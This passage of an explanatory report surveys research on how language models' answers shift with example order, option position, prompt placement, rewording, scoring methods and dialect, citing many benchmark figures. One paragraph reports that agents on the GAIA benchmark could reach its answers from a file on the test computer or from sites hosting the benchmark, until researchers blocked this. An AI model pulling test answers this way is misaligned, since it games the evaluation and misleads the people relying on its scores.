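On a news-sorting task with four examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation over different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. But when Lu and colleagues applied it to all the orders of a GPT-2 prompt, accuracy improved but still varied a lot between orders. This makes sense because, with two labels, the correction only moves a cut-off, which won't help if a bad order leaves the model unable to tell good reviews from bad ones.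 The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Example order in newer models

The best recent measurement of the effect of example order is *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on 500 questions per task, using ten sets of examples and ten orders. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation of 1.97 points, compared with 2.25 points from replacing the examples while keeping the order fixed. Order therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples.

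Both effects are much smaller than the famous cases from 2021. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.97 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. The comparison is uneven, though, because the 2021 cases were extremes and this figure is an average.

The researchers could find a good order by testing candidate orders on about 250 labelled questions, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. *Order Matters* covers open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5, whose standard deviation from reordering was 2.3 points. It does not cover the full GPT-5 or any Claude model. There appears to be no published test of example order on a current frontier model, so we don't know whether the effect has disappeared in those models.

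Using far more examples makes their order matter less. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. Lu and colleagues had found no reliable improvement from adding examples, but they used GPT-2 and much shorter prompts.

Grouping a long list of examples by label can make a model less accurate. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples this way, accuracy fell by 25.7 points on a task with 151 kinds of request. An office could easily do the same by accident, by exporting old letters from a spreadsheet sorted by department. These results come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up to 3,000 examples, and accuracy levelled off fairly early, but they didn't test different orders on those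 two models.

### Can examples hurt reasoning models?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company DeepSeek reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of its reasoning model R1. The company advises users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples.

"Consistently" is too strong, because examples can help. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted product reviews into five levels, and 30 examples raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 91.3%. The examples probably helped here because they showed where customers draw the line between four stars and five. R1 can't work that out by reasoning alone, just as it can't work out which department handles broken gates.

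A mathematics problem usually contains everything the model needs, and an example can distract the model. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models copying intermediate steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an example that shares many words with the new problem but has a different structure.

Later results are consistent with this. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read. When they answered directly, giving them one example per level instead of none raised the rank correlation between their ratings and the correct levels by 0.080. When they used their built-in reasoning, the correlation still rose, but by only 0.016. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) shows that recent models still learn from examples when they can't reason first. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra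 needed 32 examples to score above 80% on a task about a hidden arrangement of words. These results don't show whether the order of examples affects a large reasoning model.

### Which option comes first

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks A whenever it doesn't know. It would score 100% on a test where the right answer is always A, and 60% on one where it is always B.

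In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on the MMLU exam questions. They put every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, with the models' thinking modes switched off.

| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, step by step | Five examples, step by step |
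| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. That is broadly true, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen did worse than the 32-billion one in every column except the third. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more reliably, though not for GPT-5.2.

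Some models also look more reliable in English than they are in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's stayed below 4 points in all five languages tested. Li and colleagues describe models with extended thinking as nearly immune, but they base this on tests of only two models, both from DeepSeek.

All of these gaps compare averages, so a small one doesn't rule out flips.

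A model might favour an option because of its letter or its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "A" is a more common token than "D" in English, so a preference for "A" could be an example of Zhao and colleagues' common token bias. The last option, on the other hand, might benefit from being the most recent. To separate these causes, researchers can keep the options in place and shuffle only the letters. According to *GYROval* (2026), the letter mattered more in one such experiment, but researchers still disagree about the direction of the bias. The favoured position also varies by model. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last.

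### Position in a long prompt

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle, an effect now known as "lost in the middle".

The position of a fact in the prompt now matters little for simple fact-finding. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 documents, and moving the one that contained the answer changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.1 points in English and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could retrieve all 26 facts planted in a prompt that nearly filled its context window, wherever they were placed.

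Moving the task itself is another matter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, with other text around it. When that text consisted of solved problems, three of four recent Chinese models did about equally well in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens. When it consisted of unanswered questions, all four got much worse, even at 8,000 tokens:

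| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | Copies in both places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of these drops are far larger. All the models except GLM-5.1 had thinking switched on, so thinking doesn't always make a model immune to position effects.

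In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to a surrounding question, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, but they often solved the wrong problem. Ambiguity may be part of the reason, because a prompt full of unanswered questions makes it less obvious which one the user wants answered.

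### Attachments, candidates and policy clauses

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a clerk who attaches several documents should put the instruction after them, or repeat it there. This matters most when the attachments contain requests of their own, as letters from the public do. Repetition is not a complete fix for very long prompts. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models they tested still scored 10 and 12 points lower when the problem appeared earlier and again at the end than when it appeared only at the end.

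Lists of candidates are riskier because the model has to compare the items. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one the model picked. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many recommendation systems do better when the matching résumé is near the front of the list. If the list is alphabetical, the same applicants get the better positions every time. The same problem arises when models grade other models' answers.

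An employer can check whether order affects the model's choice by running each pair of résumés in both orders and counting how often the choice changes. Six candidates can be arranged in 720 orders, but six runs are enough to put each candidate in every position once. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the comparison.

There seems to be no direct test of whether the order of policy clauses affects current models. The closest evidence is the 20-document test, where position made little difference. But in that test a single document held the whole answer, whereas a decision about a late appeal may depend on both a deadline in clause 3 and an exception in clause 17. The order of clauses can also affect their meaning, for instance when one begins "subject to the above", so anyone who shuffles them to test a model has to check first that the rules still mean the same thing.

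## Is the sensitivity real, and is it shrinking?

Most of the accuracies in the last two sections come from programs that scored thousands of answers without anyone reading them. If a model scores badly with one layout, it may have got more questions wrong, or the program may have failed to recognise right answers in an unexpected form. The accuracy would look the same in either case.

### The case for a measurement error

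Programs usually score multiple-choice answers in one of two ways. Some search the reply for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B". Others pick the option that the model rates most probable as the next piece of text, which is called log-likelihood scoring. Either can go wrong when the prompt changes. If a prompt tells the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the model will give most of the probability to "I", and the small probabilities left for "A", "B", "C" and "D" may not show which option it would have named.

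In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors like this explain much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates (the fixed text around each question) for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers scored the answers with the usual scoring programs where these existed, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

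The difference was large for Gemma 2 9B on the ARC-Challenge science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a misprint. For twelve scores with range R, the standard deviation is smallest when ten of them lie exactly halfway between the highest and the lowest:

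σ ≥ √( 2 × (R/2)² / 12 ) ≈ R / 4.9

A range of 17 points would therefore require a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The real range was probably 1.7 points.

The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are evidence that the judge model isn't simply hiding real differences. The usual scoring program for MATH already recognises equivalent expressions, and the models were about as stable when scored by it as when scored by the judge.

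Older models also looked steadier when a judge scored their answers. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. So part of the apparent improvement since 2023 may come from better scoring. A famous gap from 2023 and a small one from 2026 may not be comparable if the studies marked answers differently.

The argument is weaker for rankings. When the judge scored the answers, the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes the three commercial models. If those models are well ahead of the open ones, they will rank at the top under every template and raise the correlation.

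### The same answers, question by question

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students rate 3,600 answers: 50 questions from each benchmark, answered by one model under all twelve templates. The students mostly agreed with the judge. Their ratings also reveal how often a template changed the verdict on a single question:

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates | Fleiss' κ | Implied brittleness score |
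| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 0.77 | 22% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.67 | 30% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 0.73 | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 0.79 | 20% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 0.79 | 19% |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement between the templates. It equals 1 if they all lead to the same verdict on every question, and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The last column converts it into the brittleness score from *Brittlebench*, the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that comes from the prompt. For n templates,

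brittleness = (1 − κ) × (n − 1) / n

This works because 1 − κ is the rate at which two templates disagree on a question, divided by the rate expected by chance. The chance rate is 2a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

The scores run from 19% to 30%. *Brittlebench*, which made harsher changes to the prompt, reported more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about half for most open models. So two papers with opposite messages found fairly similar instability in individual answers, at least for the stronger models.

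Gemma's results on ARC-Challenge are the clearest example. The standard deviation of its accuracy was half a point, yet 7 of the 50 questions got a different verdict under at least one template. At 90% accuracy, a κ of 0.77 means two randomly chosen templates disagree on about 0.23 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 4% of questions. At the council office, that would be about 40 letters in every thousand, with almost no change in the average, much as in the office's zero-spread example.

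These percentages are imperfect measures of sensitivity to wording. Requiring the same verdict under all twelve templates is a demanding standard, because one different verdict is enough to make a question count as unstable. A question also counts as stable if the model always gets it wrong, which probably raises the share of stable questions on a test as hard as SimpleQA. The MATH templates differed in their solved examples as well as their wording. On NarrativeQA, the students often disagreed about what counted as correct.

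### A right answer in the wrong format

A judge that accepts a right answer in any form is a fairer test of what a model knows, but most software accepts fewer forms. If the council's system reads the department from a fixed field, the letter goes unfiled when the model names the right department elsewhere in its reply.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured these two kinds of failure separately. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news excerpts into four topics. Each reply had to be a JSON object containing the topic, a passage of five to ten words copied from the text, and three distinct key phrases. The researchers wrote the same instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. Three of the models show the range of results:

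| Model | Instructions | Readable JSON | Follows every rule | Same topic as with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 98.6% | 50.3% | |
| | Rewording 1 | 31.2% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
| | Rewording 2 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| | Rewording 3 | 30.9% | 8.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 94.7% | 51.0% | |
| | Rewording 1 | 14.8% | 8.8% | 82.7% |
| | Rewording 2 | 27.8% | 15.2% | 91.9% |
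| | Rewording 3 | 96.0% | 44.7% | 93.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 97.1% | 43.2% | |
| | Rewording 1 | 96.0% | 43.5% | 91.8% |
| | Rewording 2 | 97.5% | 42.4% | 92.8% |
| | Rewording 3 | 96.8% | 40.8% | 90.8% |

With the first rewording, Qwen chose the same topic 94% of the time but produced readable JSON for less than a third of the excerpts. In one example, it correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets that turn three phrases into a list. The results for Mistral, a model of the same size, hardly changed with any of the rewordings.

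A judge that checked only the topic would have missed nearly all of Qwen's failures. These failures matter more when a program reads the reply, because it might reject the whole reply over a missing bracket that a clerk would barely notice.

Maiti and Chowdhury scored the raw output, whereas many real systems repair bad JSON or ask the model to try again. They also limited replies to 150 tokens, which may have cut some off. Because they tested only one task and no model much above 8 billion parameters, the study can't establish how often current frontier models fail this way.

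### How much changes when nothing changes

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore need to repeat the unchanged prompt and count how often the answer changes before they attribute a changed answer to rewording.

Suppose a model sorts a letter correctly with probability q₁ under one prompt and q₂ under another. Two runs of a single prompt give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2q(1 − q). For one run of each prompt, the probability is q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). Subtracting the average of the two same-prompt rates leaves

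(q₁ − q₂)²

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability q₁ = 0.9 under one prompt and q₂ = 0.7 under another. The two prompts disagree 34% of the time, but two runs of the same prompt already disagree 30% of the time on average, so changing the prompt adds 4 percentage points. A study that ran each prompt once would measure the 34% but not the 30%.

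Maiti and Chowdhury included this control by running the original instructions three times. Qwen assigned the same topic in all three runs for 97.7% of the excerpts, so any two runs disagreed on at most 2.3%. Between the original instructions and a rewording, 5% to 6% of the topics changed, so rewording had a small effect on topic. The drop in readable JSON is far too large to be chance, because the original instructions produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of excerpts.

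Hua and colleagues tried to remove the randomness instead. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

Some variation remains even then, as Rabanser and colleagues explain. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server processes many requests together, and the batch size can change how it carries out the calculation. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of its output depends on that choice. Users of reasoning models often can't set the temperature.

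A small project from 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Over five days, a team tried 26 variations of seven prompts on 14 models to see whether phrasing affected honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. The effects were inconsistent across models and tests. On the sycophancy prompts, nearly all the models' answers differed more between variations than between repeats, but this was less clear on the other two tests. The standard error for four yes-or-no verdicts can be up to 25 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4)), so the team had little chance of detecting a modest effect on any one prompt.

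### Rewording the tasks of recent agents

Rabanser and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether newer models handle rewording better, because they ran the same tests on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models acted as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or code. In the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated customer makes a request, such as a flight change, and the agent has to leave the booking database in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

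Each agent attempted every task five times with the original instructions and again with five rewordings. The prompt robustness score is accuracy with the rewordings divided by accuracy with the original instructions, capped at 1.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to resemble hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments, so they test more than a change of vocabulary. They also vary in difficulty. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a rewording names France and Paris, so the agent doesn't have to identify them. Easier versions like this could hide some of the harm the others cause.

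Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives agents prompt robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96, averaged over both benchmarks. On GAIA alone, scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. The five most accurate agents on GAIA average 0.88, modestly higher than the other ten, which average 0.79.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee high prompt robustness, though. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly, but its prompt robustness was only 0.77. This implies an accuracy of about 53% on the reworded questions, a loss of nearly 16 percentage points.

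The next table shows three models on both benchmarks. The airline figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The last column uses outcome consistency, C, which is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is each task's success rate. With five runs per task, two different runs disagree on (1 − C) × 5/8 of the tasks.

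| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Prompt robustness | Points lost to rewording | Tasks on which two identical runs disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.66 | 4.4 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.73 | 9.0 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.91 | 5.7 | 25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0 | 15% |
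| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.87 | 7.7 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0 | 11% |

The ratio needs to be read alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect ratio on the airline tasks even though it failed four times out of five, because rewording didn't make it any worse. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has a much better ratio than Haiku but loses slightly more points, because it had more right answers to begin with. The airline results also rest on only 26 tasks, so GPT-5.2's loss of 7.7 points is equivalent to failing two more of them.

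Most of the agents coped well with simulated tool failures and changes in data formats, but surprisingly, a casually worded request could still throw them off. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading will often still lead to the right one. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and each later step builds on the results.

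### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. They conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks, but on GAIA they found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's predecessor here is presumably GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, since the version of GPT-5.2 in the table scored 0.72 overall on GAIA and GPT-5.5 scored 0.79.

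How small the gain in reliability looks depends partly on the scale. Across both benchmarks, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the best agent, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. But reliability includes scores for tool failures and data formats that were already close to 1 for most models, so it had less room to improve. Going from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score.

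The agents' stated confidence has improved unevenly. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but identifying which tasks they got right is harder. For a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure on the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's stated confidence was higher for the success 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for guessing. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in distinguishing successes from failures, and some of the newest models were worse at it than earlier ones.

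The Princeton researchers also reported problems with their own measurements. An earlier version of their consistency formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that host the benchmark, and they blocked access to both. The figures here come from the corrected version.

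### Which part has shrunk

The average loss from rewording seems to be shrinking. GPT-5.5 lost less than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks, and in *Brittlebench* the most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points. The headline figures probably overstate the decline since 2023, because much of Llama 2's variation disappeared with better scoring.

Larger changes to a test can still affect scores substantially, even for the strongest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two set-ups may differ in much more than wording, such as how the model keeps track of earlier steps, so the 30-point gap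 doesn't measure prompt sensitivity. However, it does show that a score from one set-up may be a poor guide to performance in another.

There is much less evidence that individual answers have become more stable. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as many tasks right as GPT-5.2, and its prompt robustness was 0.91, up from 0.73. But two identical runs of GPT-5.5 still disagreed on about a quarter of the tasks, almost the same share as for GPT-5.2. Runs with different wordings probably disagree at least as often, since rewording can only add to the average disagreement between repeats. Nobody seems to have published the disagreement rate between differently worded runs for a recent frontier model. Rabanser and colleagues have five repeats and five rewordings of every task, which should be enough to calculate it, but their robustness score compares only the averages.

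## Do models work less well for people who write in a dialect or in a style of their own?

An office can settle on one layout for its prompt, but it has no say in how residents write. Their letters can depart from standard written English in several ways:

| Kind of difference | Example | Who writes like this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialect | "My bin needs emptied." | Many people in Scotland |
| Idiolect | "Bin. Ignored. Third time. Thoughts?" | One resident, in every letter |
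| Second-language writing | "I live here since five years." | People whose first language uses the present tense here |
| Typing error | "My bni was not emptied." | Anyone in a hurry |

Unlike a typing error, a dialect follows rules, and its speakers keep to them as consistently as other people keep to the rules of the standard language. Linguists have known this about African American English since William Labov's work in the 1970s (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*). In that dialect, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school. Speakers can also leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun".

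"The lorry be blocking my gate" describes something that keeps happening, whereas "the lorry blocking my gate" can describe what is happening now. Anyone who mistakes "be" for a careless "is" might send someone to move a lorry that has already left.

A sentence in dialect may contain no misspelt words, so tests with typos, such as those in *Brittlebench*, are weak evidence of how well models handle dialect.

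A model may misunderstand a letter written in dialect, or it may understand the letter but treat the writer as less educated or less deserving. Most research on wrong answers tests only for misunderstanding.

### Converting test questions by rule

The same exam question is hard to find in two dialects. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) therefore made dialect versions of questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English using grammar rules from an atlas of English varieties. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always studying" or "She always be studying".

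They converted three sets of questions into six varieties of English but left the answer options and any supporting text in standard English. The sets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and the MMLU exam questions. The table shows accuracy on two of the sets. The last column gives the share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in standard English but got wrong in the dialect.

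| Variety of English | BoolQ, Gemma 2B | BoolQ, Mistral 7B | BoolQ, GPT-4o mini | MMLU, GPT-4o mini | MMLU, right answers lost by GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 71.3% | 85.4% | 87.7% | 71.5% | |
| Chicano | 72.0% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 65.4% | 4.8% |
| Appalachian | 70.9% | 83.2% | 85.7% | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Southern | 69.2% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| African American | 67.7% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 69.2% | 7.7% |
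| Indian | 68.1% | 81.2% | 85.4% | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Singaporean | 66.5% | 79.8% | 84.6% | 68.7% | 11.2% |

Accuracy was usually lower in dialect, but mostly by less than 5 points. On SciQ, no model lost more than 2.6.

Much of GPT-4o mini's 6.1-point drop for Chicano English on MMLU, which looks like its worst result, comes from a change in the questions. Pan and colleagues left out questions that the rules didn't alter, so the Chicano set has 6,772 questions and the standard English set has 11,672. GPT-4o mini scored 65.4% on the smaller set and kept 95.2% of the answers it had got right in standard English. Its standard-English accuracy on those same questions can't have been above 65.4 / 0.952 = 68.7%. At least 2.8 of the 6.1 points therefore come from the smaller set being harder.

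The results fit the idea that dialect differs greatly from most training text. Pan and colleagues measured each question's perplexity with a model trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Perplexity rose substantially after conversion to dialect, most of all for Singaporean English, which also had the largest drops in performance on BoolQ. But six varieties are too few to show that perplexity causes the drops.

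### Why the two measures differ

GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU was only 2.3 points lower in African American English than in standard English, but it missed 7.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English. Since it had answered 71.5% correctly in standard English, these new errors lowered its accuracy by about 0.077 × 71.5 = 5.5 points. It must therefore have gained about 3.2 points on questions it had got wrong in standard English. These figures are approximate because the two sets of questions differ slightly.

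Pan and colleagues emphasise the lost answers because these show where a model could answer a question in standard English but failed in dialect. But this measure ignores the answers gained, so almost any rewording would produce a loss. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of questions correctly and picks at random from four options on the rest. It scores 70%, with 10 points from lucky picks. If a harmless rewording makes it pick again, it loses three-quarters of those lucky picks, or 7.5 points. That is nearly 11% of its right answers, even though its average accuracy hasn't changed.

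Something like this seems to have happened to Gemma 2B. When MMLU questions were put into African American English, it got wrong 15.6% of those it had answered correctly in standard English, yet its overall accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points. It scored only 34% in standard English, so many of its right answers were probably guesses.

A fair test would also reword each question in standard English and count how many of the model's right answers become wrong. If rewording alone made 5% of GPT-4o mini's right answers wrong, dialect would explain only about 2.7 of the 7.7 percentage points. Without this control, the change in average accuracy is the better measure of whether dialect speakers get worse answers overall.

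### Three rules behind much of the loss

Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three of them did much of the damage:

- "It" in place of "there", as in "It's a man at the door".
- Leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "She a doctor".
- "Y'all" for "you".

On the questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the right answers lost when the questions were put into the full dialect. The share was between 64% and 85% in African American, Appalachian and Southern English. These shares can't be added together because they come from different questions.

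These are again right answers that became wrong, and some would have become wrong after any rewording. But dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, so the models evidently weren't equally sensitive to every small edit. Many of the rules that did lower accuracy occur in more than one dialect, so training on a few of them might help several groups of speakers.

### When speakers rewrite the questions

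Rules can produce sentences that no speaker would write. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was lost. The benchmark is called ReDial.

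| Model | Standard English | African American English | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 |

Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%.

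GPT-4o's large loss comes mainly from one kind of task. On 240 planning problems, which ask how long a set of partly overlapping steps will take, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Those problems account for about 113 of the 141 correct answers it lost overall. On the other tasks, its accuracy fell by about 2.9 points, close to what Pan and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its loss on the planning problems shrank from 47 points to 10.

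Some of the errors look like misreadings. One programming task began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave a name for the function. GPT-4o took this as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the dialect was simply harder to read by adding typos to the standard versions until they matched the dialect versions in perplexity. The two larger models in this test, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did worse on the dialect, so perplexity doesn't explain all of the drop in performance, at least for those models.

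### Human-written and generated dialect

Lin and colleagues also used rules to add dialect grammar to the standard versions, much as Multi-VALUE does. Accuracy generally fell further as they added more features, but even the most heavily altered prompts lowered it less than the speakers' versions did. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest that their own results may understate the problem.

That may be right, but the speakers changed more than grammar. For instance, they turned "encode the answer" into "wrap it up", which is less specific and less formal. Many of the original problems also come from well-known benchmarks, and a model that had seen them in training might do worse after any thorough rewrite. To separate these effects from dialect, ReDial would need a third version of each problem that people had rewritten in casual standard English.

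Rule-based programs can also exaggerate a dialect. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists who are native speakers rated the atlas features that most of these programs rely on. Their ratings of how common each feature is matched the atlas only 34% of the time. An earlier program put "thou" into a message in Irish English, which the Irish annotators found archaic, and kept the American "linen closet" where an Irish writer would say "hot press". Generated dialect can therefore contain too much unusual grammar and too little local vocabulary, and these errors could make the measured loss in performance too large or too small.

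Having a language model write the dialect raises other problems. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted MMLU questions this way and found much larger losses in accuracy than Pan and colleagues did. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science and from 82.1% to 74.5% on science and mathematics. Speakers rated a sample of the converted sentences 8 out of 10 for realism on average. But when Zhou and colleagues converted questions back into standard English, they measured 93.7% equivalence in meaning, so changes in meaning may explain part of the loss.

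Models also misrepresent the dialect and its speakers when they write in it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write invented interviews and tweets in the dialect, then compared them with interviews and tweets from real speakers. Llama 3 8B used the habitual "be" only 14% as often as the speakers did. The invented life stories were full of poverty and gangs, with basketball or the army as a way out. A test that uses model-written dialect may therefore partly measure how one model responds to another model's stereotypes.

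Pan, Lin and Zhou and their colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. There seems to be no published test of how accurately a frontier model from 2026 answers prompts written in dialect. The early reasoning model o1-preview lost only 2.6 points, which is a reason to expect smaller losses now, but it is one model and its successors have changed a great deal.

### Can models recognise a dialect?

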